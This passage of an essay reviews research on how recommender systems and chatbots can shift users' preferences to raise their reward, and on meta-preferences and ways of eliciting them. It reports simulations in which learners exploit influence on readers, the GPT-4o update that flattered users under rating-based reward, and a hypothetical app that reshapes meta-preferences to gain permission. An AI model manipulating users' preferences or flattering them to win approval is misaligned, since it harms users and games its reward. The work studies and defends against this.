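Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Readers became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and those who got articles they liked used it more. Population-based training made the predictions improve faster, but it also made readers' interests drift sooner and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, this training increased drift only for those that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it for weaker ones. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence on readers' interests.

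They also tried a countermeasure called *context swapping*, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it does not benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the news simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and found that swapping reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommenders more accurate. In this simulation, accurate recommenders showed people the same topics more often, which was enough to change their interests.

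### Three technical remedies

Everitt and colleagues propose to stop changes in the user's opinions from affecting the reward. The designers train a separate model of what the user liked at the start, then reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the user makes. In the earlier example, the model would keep predicting a click on 40% of left-wing posts however many right-wing posts the user had seen. Showing a right-wing post would still reduce the reward by 0.3 clicks, but would no longer increase later rewards.

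This works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, without the effects of anything they have read since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the app offered it on its own. According to *Discovering Agents* (2022), however, developers usually fit such models to past clicks, so the predictions still depend on how people react to recommendations. If earlier users clicked on more left-wing posts after seeing right-wing ones, a model fitted to their clicks could reward the recommender for showing right-wing posts to increase clicks on left-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a fixed model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would still see very little of it.

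In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) allow the preferences used as a reference point to change. They train a model on past interactions to predict how an undeployed recommender would shift users' preferences. They then reward the recommender according to how much users would value its chosen items under each of three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if shown items at random. They call the change under random recommendations a "natural" preference shift.

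The tests used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. These users chose less erratically when their tastes lay in certain areas, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift their tastes there.

| What the designers reward | Value to users as they are | Value to users as they were | Value to users after "natural" shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
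| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement showed users items they would originally have considered slightly worse than nothing. The penalised version got 30% less engagement. It scored higher in the last two columns, as expected, because the designers rewarded it for those scores. More encouragingly, a version trained entirely on the learned model of users, without access to their true preferences, scored almost as well (5.61 and 4.43).

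Carroll and colleagues assume that they know how preferences produce choices, so their method needs a behavioural model, just as inverse reinforcement learning does. In their simulation, a somewhat wrong model did little harm. They also use a random feed to represent having no recommender, although someone watching random videos is not living as they would without the app. Their method has to predict the effects of untried recommenders, so it needs past data from many different ones.

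Farquhar and colleagues offer a more general method, which includes Everitt and colleagues' fixed model as a special case. They call a quantity *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what value it should have. Their *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action on the reward that do not pass through a delicate quantity.

Their example is a robot that has to reach an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and collects the 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward for every action as if the person were still standing on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way,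 and the objective gives it no reason to prevent such accidents.

In a recommender, the delicate quantity is users' preferences, and the method has three further requirements. The designers must choose a default for how preferences would have developed. They must also estimate the reward from a user who saw one set of posts but has the preferences that a different set would have produced. No experiment can measure this beyond a single step, so they need a simulator or additional assumptions. Finally, preferences must be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on them is unlikely to do harm.

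Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. In the news simulation, however, readers' interests drifted because they came to like whatever they saw. The method slowed this drift without any meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### Which preferences should count

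Each remedy requires a choice of which of a person's preferences to judge by once they have changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). To give the remedies the best chance of working, they assume that the designers already know all the preferences a person might come to have and what would cause each one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues add a *cognitive state* θ, which covers a person's preferences, beliefs and moods, and give each cognitive state its own reward function R_θ. A transition rule

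T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. One action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. To say what the system should aim for, the designers must decide which R_θ scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, which amount to eight definitions of alignment.

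In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a believer. If it does nothing, he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Bob the believer rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. The table shows the totals under four of the definitions over three evenings, starting with the original Bob.

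| Whose preferences score each evening | Show them every evening | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is that evening (*real-time reward*) | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end (*final reward*) | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start (*initial reward*) | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system (*natural shifts reward*) | −300 | 30 |

Real-time reward permits the influence because, although the first evening's reward is −100, Bob then enjoys the next two. Over two evenings, showing the theories gives a total reward of 0 and doing nothing gives 20, so the incentive appears only with the third evening. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and cannot change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead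 will always bring the change about. Carroll and colleagues also argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement use roughly the real-time definition of reward, because such systems count each click when the user makes it.

However, planning less far ahead is not always safer. Clickbait attracts people today but erodes their trust later, so only a system optimised for immediate results has an incentive to show it. YouTube's developers explored longer planning partly to avoid this problem.

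Final reward is even more permissive because it never counts the original Bob's objections. Even with a single evening, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this definition to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it. By then, the response may have influenced their judgement through flattery or an air of authority.

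Initial reward protects Bob here, and it roughly matches the fixed model that Everitt and colleagues proposed. But if Bob is a believer when the designers record his preferences, the totals become 300 for showing the theories and −300 for leaving him alone. The system will then keep him a believer, and convert him again if he returns to his old outlook. Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In another of the paper's examples, Derek longs to become a poet but would hate the life if he had it. The system keeps urging him to become one because that is what he originally wanted.

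Natural shifts reward resembles the path-specific objective and the 2022 proposal by Carroll and colleagues. It gives the same totals as initial reward in the table because Bob would not have changed by himself. It takes account of changes in people's views that happen without the system, but it rules out aiming for any improvement that only the system could bring about. Derek would not have changed without encouragement either, so it leads to the same bad advice for him as initial reward.

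The other four definitions do no better overall. One maximises real-time reward but forbids any departure from how Bob would have developed without the system, so often the system can only do nothing. Another considers only the current step, so the system recommends clickbait. A third lets the designers choose which version of Bob is the authority, which leaves the whole decision to them. The last accepts a plan only if every possible version of Bob considers it at least as good as doing nothing. The original Bob will reject any plan that includes conspiracy theories, so again the system does nothing.

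Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once it does, she has energy and is glad of the nudges. The definitions that protect Bob also leave Diana without exercise. Real-time reward gets her exercising, but it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. No rule that uses only these numbers can treat the two cases differently.

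The examples are deliberately small, and they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which it may not for an app that has to show something. Still, they weaken the hope that better inference would solve the problem, because the designers in them have nothing left to infer. Those designers still lack a way to tell which changes a person would welcome, and the three technical remedies ignore that distinction too.

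Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging how preferences develop instead of choosing one set to satisfy. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and as partly shaped by the tools people use. In their framework, a system's actions influence both the world and the person's preferences, and designers should keep the influence on preferences within bounds. In their view, people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on sound beliefs and protected from manipulation, and that leave people more capable.

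These criteria use information missing from Carroll and colleagues' numbers. Bob's conversion rests on false beliefs, whereas Diana might well endorse hers the next morning. But someone has to measure whether a person endorses a change on reflection, and clicks will not show that. Kanwal and Tran add that asking people about their preferences also helps form those preferences, so a survey would not be a neutral check.

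### Evidence from real AI systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Standard evaluations and tests with a small group of users had looked good before the release, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

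The system clearly became better at winning approval and worse at helping, which fits Carroll and colleagues' concern about judgements that people make after reading a response. But this is not evidence that the model changed anyone's preferences. People may have enjoyed flattery all along, in which case the model merely learned an existing taste, as in the first row of the table about the video app. OpenAI's account does not include what users wanted before and after, and nobody could have worked that out from the ratings alone.

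A survey can measure people's views directly. In the experiment on X, users who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with slightly more conservative policy priorities than those who stayed on the chronological one. Their beliefs about the policies may have changed, rather than what they wanted. Someone who cares about low prices and secure jobs may still care about both after a good argument about a policy's effects changes their mind about it. To tell the two kinds of change apart, an experimenter would have to ask people separately what they expect a policy to do and what they value.

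The experiment on X also tests only one part of the fourth premise. It shows that a feed can change opinions, which is the first condition for an incentive to change them. The simulations show that an algorithm can learn to exploit such an effect when its reward depends on it. Neither kind of study has shown a deployed recommender changing people's preferences to raise its own score. Accidental influence is enough for the argument against observation, though, because it also changes preferences.

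### Users who train the system

Many people also change their behaviour to influence what an app learns about them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and colleagues (2024) built a music player and gave participants different accounts of how it chose songs. Those who were told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who were told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that they adapted their behaviour to recommenders in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked so that the app would not flood them with more of the same.

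Such users may skip clips they would enjoy. Suppose a viewer would get 1 unit of value from a clip about a celebrity divorce, but expects that watching it will bring ten similar clips next week, each worth −0.2 to them. Watching is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so they scroll past. An observer who considers only the clip will conclude that the viewer dislikes it. If the app stops using watch time to choose future clips, the same viewer will watch the clip, and the observer will conclude that the viewer's tastes have changed.

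When a viewer scrolls past a video that interests them in order to influence next week's feed, the app has changed the relation between their preference and their behaviour, but not the preference itself. A developer could allow for this by modelling users as planning ahead, but would need to know what each user believes about the algorithm, and those beliefs may be wrong. The viewer is also trying to tell the app something about what they want to see, and it has given them no better way to do so than pretending not to be interested.

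## Preferences about one's own preferences

A viewer may also scroll past the clip about the celebrity divorce because they find such clips interesting and wish they did not. This wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have, and an app that inferred only how much they enjoy gossip would miss it. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender must take meta-preferences into account to avoid manipulating its users.

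### Wanting to want

Someone has a meta-preference if they would rather have a particular preference themselves than lack it or have a different one. A parent who wants their child to like vegetables has an ordinary preference, because the taste is the child's.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in 1971. He called wanting a drug a first-order desire, and wanting to be free of that desire a second-order one. He was most interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel the craving to understand it, without wanting to act on it. This doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes the three addicts Frankfurt compared. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants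 to act on the desire to abstain. The willing addict is happy to act on the craving, and the wanton addict does not care which desire they act on.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, put the idea into notation in 1974. In his decision theory people rank propositions, and "I prefer the drug to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so a person can rank it too. If D is taking the drug, A is abstaining and ≻ means "is preferred to", the unwilling addict has these two preferences:

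D ≻ A

(A ≻ D) ≻ (D ≻ A)

The two preferences do not contradict each other, because they compare different things. Some philosophers still doubt that a rational person could have both. They argue that if the drug really is better by the addict's own standards, wanting it is useful because it leads the addict to take it. This objection works if ≻ stands for a final verdict that takes everything into account. It is much weaker if ≻ can also stand for a craving, as it can under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition of preference.

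The economist Amartya Sen criticised other economists for using a single preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what they should do and their actual choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he proposed using *metarankings*, which are rankings of preference orderings. A viewer might have one ordering that describes what they watch, another that describes what would make them happiest, and a third that takes into account the neighbour who can hear the television through the wall. They could rank the third highest even though the second would make them happier.

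It is easy to confuse meta-preferences with other attitudes. The table compares them for a viewer who enjoys gossip clips.

| Attitude | Example | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Enjoys gossip clips | Watching some |
| Long-term goal | Wants to read twenty books this year | Reading them, however tempting the clips remain |
| Moral belief | Thinks gossip wrongs the people it is about | Nothing, since a belief is true or false |
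| Meta-preference | Wishes they did not enjoy gossip clips | Not enjoying them |
| Preference about future preferences | Wants to have lost the taste by next year | Losing it by then |
| Preference-change preference | Wants to lose it by finding better things to watch, not because an app secretly retrained them | A change that comes about in that way |

A long-term goal is often the reason for a meta-preference. For example, someone who wants to read twenty books may wish that gossip clips tempted them less. If they read all twenty and the clips still tempted them as much, they would have met the goal without getting their wish. A moral belief can also exist without a meta-preference, as when someone thinks gossip is wrong but is content to enjoy it.

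Ashton and Franklin do not always keep to these distinctions. They say a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now but not their "meta preference towards being healthy". By their own definition, that is a long-term goal, because its object is the person's health. They call preferences about future preferences *conative preferences*. Their example is an introverted professor who acts like an extravert to teach well. But the professor wants to be a good teacher, which does not require wanting to enjoy company.

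### An addict, a mushroom and a new genre

Ashton and Franklin sort likes and dislikes by whether the person likes having them.

| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this attitude | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this attitude | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

A guilty pleasure is something a person enjoys but wishes they didn't, such as a film. People can also have a guilty hatred, where they dislike something, such as exercise, and dislike that about themselves.

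The willing addict's craving counts as a righteous pleasure and the unwilling addict's as a guilty one, though the unwilling addict may no longer get much pleasure from it. The wanton addict fits neither row and would need a third, for tastes that people have no opinion about. That row would probably also include much of what people watch on an ordinary evening.

One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because they feel they are missing out on a whole cuisine. This is a guilty hatred, though the term doesn't require actual guilt. The wish to like mushrooms is also a preference about the future, which the table does not record. As Ashton and Franklin point out, a person can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. Two people in the same cell may therefore want opposite things from a recipe app. One wants mushroom dishes so they can acquire the taste,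 while the other wishes they had grown up liking mushrooms but doesn't intend to eat any now.

A third case is a viewer who never watched documentaries, and had no opinion about whether to like them, until an app promoted some. They now enjoy documentaries and are glad that they do, so this is now a righteous pleasure. But when the promotion began, the viewer had no meta-preference for the app to respect or violate. They approved only after the change, as Bob approved of conspiracy theories once he believed them. If the viewer then learns that the app hid everything else for a month, they may still be glad of the taste but object to how they got it, in which case the change would satisfy their meta-preference but violate their preference-change preference.

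### Why causal analysis may not be enough

Ashton and Franklin object to the technical remedies for manipulation because people want some of the changes these remedies discourage. Their argument has six steps.

1. Recommenders change what people like.
2. People welcome some of these changes.
3. A recommender can cause a welcome change in the same way as an unwelcome one.
4. Knowing what caused a change therefore does not show whether it was welcome.
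5. Whether a change is welcome depends on the person's meta-preferences.
6. A recommender that is to prevent only unwelcome changes must therefore learn people's meta-preferences.

The experiment on X supports the first step, at least for small changes in policy priorities. Ashton and Franklin offer examples for the second step. They don't give data on how common welcome changes are, but a few such changes are enough for the argument.

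Suppose that a feed shows Ana and Ben the same true-crime clips, and each goes from picking true crime 20% of the time to 60%. Under a random feed both would have stayed at 20%, so the feed's effect is 40 percentage points in each case. Ana is pleased to have a new hobby, while Ben sleeps badly and wishes he had never started, but a penalty on the recommender's influence would be the same for both.

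A causal graph could distinguish Ana from Ben if it included a node for meta-preferences, but someone would still have to measure them. This supports Ashton and Franklin's claim that causal analysis *alone* is not enough. Meta-preferences alone are not enough either, because if Ben objects only to tastes he acquired through autoplay, someone also has to find out whether autoplay caused this taste.

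The fifth step is a more doubtful guide to what a recommender should do, because people can welcome a change that rests on a falsehood, as Bob did. One could instead count only what Bob would welcome if he were calm and fully informed. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, and they might not want their calmer selves to decide for them. That is a fair point about whose reflection should count, but a designer can refuse to spread falsehoods without consulting anyone's meta-preferences.

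The conclusion is also slightly too strong, since an app could give people controls for acting on their meta-preferences without ever learning what these were. Preventing every change is not a safe alternative because it could trap people in preferences they want to leave behind, as Ashton and Franklin note.

### Locking up one's own money

People who watch an hour of gossip and wish they didn't enjoy it leave the same viewing record as people who watch it happily. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, lists other patterns that a model of true preferences plus random error cannot easily capture. People procrastinate although they would rather do the task, and some are prejudiced without wanting to be. When someone's words and actions conflict, an AI that assumes people know and pursue their true reward function has no reason to believe one over the other.

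The best behavioural evidence of meta-preferences comes from *commitment devices*, arrangements by which people restrict their own later choices. Odysseus used one when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account of this kind at a rural bank in the Philippines. Customers who opened one chose a date or a target amount, and could not withdraw their money before reaching it except in an emergency. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so customers got no financial reward for accepting the restriction.

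The researchers offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. Of these, 167 also bought a locked money box to which only the bank had the key. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in the control group. The difference was 81% of what clients had saved before the experiment, even though the average includes people who turned the offer down.

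In an earlier survey, the researchers had asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month. Ten or fifteen minutes later, they asked about 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27.5% of clients were less patient in the first choice than in the second, which suggests that they expected to be more patient in future than they were now. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account. Men showed a similar tendency, but it was not statistically significant. About 20% of clients showed the opposite pattern, which did not predict who would open the account.

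Ashraf and colleagues therefore have evidence that some people know they will be tempted and will act to stop themselves. What the other 508 clients wanted is less clear. They may have had no trouble saving, had trouble without realising it, needed the cash, or distrusted the bank. The clients who most needed protection from temptation could have been among those who refused.

Even the 202 clients who accepted the account may not have had a meta-preference in the strict sense. Nearly half were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration, and the account would help them save whether or not they minded being tempted. A client might also have locked the money away to keep it from relatives. At most, opening the account shows which desire the client wanted to act on (Frankfurt's second-order volition), not whether the client wished to be rid of the urge to spend.

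Commitment devices also work only where restricting an action can help. A bank can stop someone from spending, but someone who wants to like mushrooms has no comparable device. And people do not always keep their commitments. If a viewer sets a thirty-minute limit on an app and overrides it every night, the two behaviours conflict, and an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption to decide between them.

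### A feed user with two systems

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user of a feed as having an impulsive system and a reflective one, and they explicitly assume that the reflective system's preferences are the person's actual preferences. The reflective system decides whether to open the app, but whenever a clip appeals to the impulsive system, the user goes on to the next clip before the reflective system can intervene.

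The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a clip to the reflective system while it still wants to watch.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each clip, that the reflective system wants another.
- p is the probability that a clip hooks the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective system still wants clips. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each clip brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective system has had enough, but the user keeps watching for as long as the impulsive system stays hooked. This lasts p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each clip costs the user W and gives nothing in return. Adding the two phases together gives:

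average clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective system foresees this, so the user does not open the app. The table shows what the equations imply for several feeds when W is 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Clips watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
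| At the limit | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Three of these feeds keep people watching for eight clips, but their benefits are 2, 4 and 8. An app that records only the number of clips cannot distinguish them.

The table also shows why more engagement can mean less benefit. Raising p adds clips only to the second phase, so each extra clip reduces the user's benefit by W. Viewing keeps rising until the benefit reaches zero, and then the user stops coming. An app that maximises viewing and can vary only p will therefore settle at the point where its users gain nothing. When a user quits, the viewing data still can't be used to determine whether the clips were too dull or too moreish, because viewing falls to zero either way.

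Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed people watch most is not the one that benefits them most, it must be more moreish than that one, hold their interest for longer with less valuable clips, or do both. The padded feed is an example of the second, which can happen without an impulsive system. It resembles a series of long instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

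Moreishness is not always bad, however, because gripping clips may also be better. If v were 2 + p in the original feed, the benefit would rise from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then fall. Viewing is also a good guide to benefit if few clips are moreish and all are about equally valuable. A platform could check for moreishness by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. In the model, people stay an average of p/(1 − p) clips longer than they wanted, so an average of three extra clips would mean that p is 0.75.

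In this model, people's tastes stay fixed, but a feed can still harm them. This harm depends entirely on the assumption that only the reflective system's preferences count. If the impulsive system's enjoyment counted too, the second phase would not be a pure loss. Wanting to stop after five clips is an ordinary preference about how to spend the evening. It becomes a meta-preference only if the user also wishes that the sixth clip did not tempt them.

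### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter to test whether its feed gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension hid each user's Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order, without labels, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

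| Engagement-based feed compared with the chronological one | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the tweets expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger readers felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

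Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but participants in the audit liked its choices only slightly better overall and liked its political choices less. This fits the pattern in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, although the audit did not measure how long each participant would have spent on each tweet. The slight overall preference for the algorithm's choices also counts against the simpler view that ranking by engagement gives people the opposite of what they want.

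Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of their twenty or so. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by people on the other side of politics and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group.

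The limited supply of tweets may explain part of this. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents, but the algorithm had picked about half of their twenty tweets for engagement, and the twenty may have included few civil ones. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the simulated feed had much less hostility towards opponents and did not show more content from the reader's own side. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit captured each feed at only one moment.

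Northwestern University (2026) describes a later two-month experiment with weekly surveys. One feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often, and more to constructive dialogue. This feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment of the platform.

Neither study measured meta-preferences. A participant in the audit who said they wanted an angry tweet about the other party may have wished they did not enjoy such tweets, but the survey had no question about this. The audit shows that what people say they want can differ from what holds their attention, but both are evidence about ordinary preferences.

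### Which preferences should win

A system may learn someone's meta-preferences and find that they conflict with what the person wants now. If it checks preferences against meta-preferences, it seems to need something else to check the meta-preferences against, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person who commits decisively to a desire settles the question at every higher level. Critics have asked why that commitment should be final. Armstrong sets a practical limit of three levels above ordinary preferences, because an endless series might never converge on an answer.

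He also gives an example in which a higher level matters. Most people would not want their choice between two desserts to depend on a third that they do not order. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule, because removing the largest slice changes which one is second-largest. On reflection, the guest may prefer to let manners override consistency, which is a preference about a meta-preference. Few people have views this elaborate about gossip clips, so a recommender could stop at the highest level at which a person has any opinion, which would be a low level for most clips.

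Explaining why reflective preferences should have more authority than others is a harder problem than the regress. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A viewer may wish they did not love romantic comedies because their friends tease them about it. That wish is a meta-preference, but it is hard to see why it should outrank the love of the films. Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. In the Twitter audit, the tweets people said they wanted still attacked their opponents.

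The case for reflection is much stronger when someone has a prejudice and wants to be rid of it. That person rejects the preference for reasons they would defend, whereas the viewer with the mocking friends might drop the wish after finding better friends. A system would therefore need to know why someone has a meta-preference as well as what it is.

It would also need information about how strong the meta-preference is. Armstrong assumes for simplicity that higher-order preferences override all lower ones, while Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Suppose a clip is worth 10 to a viewer who mildly wishes they did not enjoy it, and granting this wish is worth 1. Under Armstrong's rule, the app would withhold the clip, and the viewer would lose 10 to gain 1. Weighing the two preferences against each other would avoid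 this, but it requires a common scale. Choices between clips do not supply one, since even the inferred gaps in value between clips depend on the observer's assumption about σ.

Armstrong notes that someone who wants to procrastinate less may not want this at the cost of their imagination, and he suggests that an even higher-level preference for imagination could overrule part of that wish. He advises that an AI stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about.

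A system could also use meta-preferences only to decide how it influences people's tastes, and use their current tastes to decide what to show them. The app would then show the gossip clip if the viewer asked for it but would not try to strengthen the habit. Neither level of preference would always override the other, but this approach is difficult to apply in a feed, where showing a clip may both satisfy a taste and strengthen it.

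A recommender may also influence meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system required to respect them could change them first, and so gain permission for changes its users would once have refused, though they do not know how easy this would be. Suppose our viewer wishes they did not enjoy gossip. For a month, the app shows them cheerful clips about how healthy it is to stop feeling guilty about small pleasures. The viewer comes to agree, and the app then fills the feed with gossip. If the viewer did not object to the clips, checking each step against their meta-preferences at the time would have found nothing wrong.

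The viewer might object to the method if they knew about it, but the app could also try to change their preferences about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin cite philosophical work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences and usually change only after something as serious as a chronic illness. That would make the app's strategy slower but not impossible.

Armstrong points out that an AI can also influence which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. As a precaution, he suggests inferring preferences from data the AI cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. The inferred preferences would be out of date, as they would be with a fixed model of the user. The precaution would also be of little use for an app that had chosen the person's clips throughout that year, because the app could already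 have influenced their behaviour.

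## What asking can show that watching cannot

An app that has chosen someone's clips all year has no record of what they would have watched without it, but it can ask them what they want. The last premise of the case against observation is that asking provides information that watching misses.

A question can include options that the person has never had. It can also state the facts, so that the answer does not depend on what the person already believes. People can also say things that their choices do not show, such as why they liked a clip or whether they are glad they did.

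| What behaviour leaves open | A question that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether someone dislikes an option or never had it | "If you could have either, which would you take?" |
| Whether they want an outcome or misjudge its chances | "Suppose the chance is exactly 10%. What would you do?" |
| Which feature of an option attracted them | "Why did you pick that one?" |
| Which of two conflicting choices was a mistake | "Would you change either of these?" |
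| Whether they are content with what they like | "Would you rather not enjoy these clips?" |

Two doctors may both treat patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack, one because missing a heart attack would be so bad and the other only because they overestimate the risk. An interviewer could distinguish them by asking what they would do if a reliable test put the risk at exactly 10%, since only the first would still treat the patient. All such questions depend on people understanding them and meaning what they say.

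### Saving for care or for heirs

Economists have used questions like these to find out why retired people save. Standard theory predicts that people will run down their savings in retirement, but many older Americans hardly do. They may want to leave the money to their heirs, or they may be keeping it in case they need long-term care, meaning help with everyday activities such as washing, dressing and eating. Between a third and a half of older Americans will spend time in a nursing home, where a private room costs an average of $92,000 a year.

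People's savings look the same whether they are saving for care or for their heirs, because the same dollar pays for care if the saver needs it and goes to the heirs if not. The size of the inheritance doesn't show why someone saved either, since a person who saved only for care and then died suddenly will leave a large one.

To separate the two motives, Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues asked 1,241 single Americans about choices they would probably never face (*Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, 2020). All were at least 55 and had accounts with the investment company Vanguard. Half had more than $528,000 in financial wealth.

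In one question, respondents imagined that they had exactly a year to live, would need care throughout it and had $100,000. They had to divide the money between their own spending during the year and their heirs, and could not move any from one to the other later. Many kept almost all of it for themselves. With $200,000 they tended to leave more, although many still left nothing. Real savers never have to divide their money like this, so wealth data cannot show how they would do it.

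Another question fixed people's beliefs as well as their options by asking them to imagine being 80, with a 25% chance of needing care for all of the next year and $100,000 to split between two plans. Each dollar in the first plan would pay $4 if they needed care, each dollar in the second would pay $1 if they did not, and neither plan would pay anything otherwise. The scenario also specified that they had no other money, insurance covered their medical bills, public care was unavailable, and they could not keep or give away anything left over.

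Most people put between $30,000 and $50,000 into the care plan. That would give them $120,000 to $200,000 in a year when they needed care and $50,000 to $70,000 in a year when they did not. Since the question stated the 25% chance of needing care, an exaggerated fear of needing a nursing home should not have affected the answer. Respondents first had to answer comprehension questions, then gave their answer on a slider with no starting position that might have influenced them.

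Ameriks and colleagues used the answers, together with data on wealth, to estimate a model of saving. In this model, when someone spends x thousand dollars on care or leaves that much to their heirs, one more dollar is worth

[v × (x + k)]^(−γ)

Here γ measures aversion to risk, while v and k take one pair of values for care and another for heirs. A lower v makes extra dollars more valuable. A negative k means that the spending is a necessity, on which the person must spend at least −k. Someone dividing W thousand dollars will stop when the last dollar is worth the same in both uses. At that point γ cancels out:

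v_care × (x + k_care) = v_heirs × (W − x + k_heirs)

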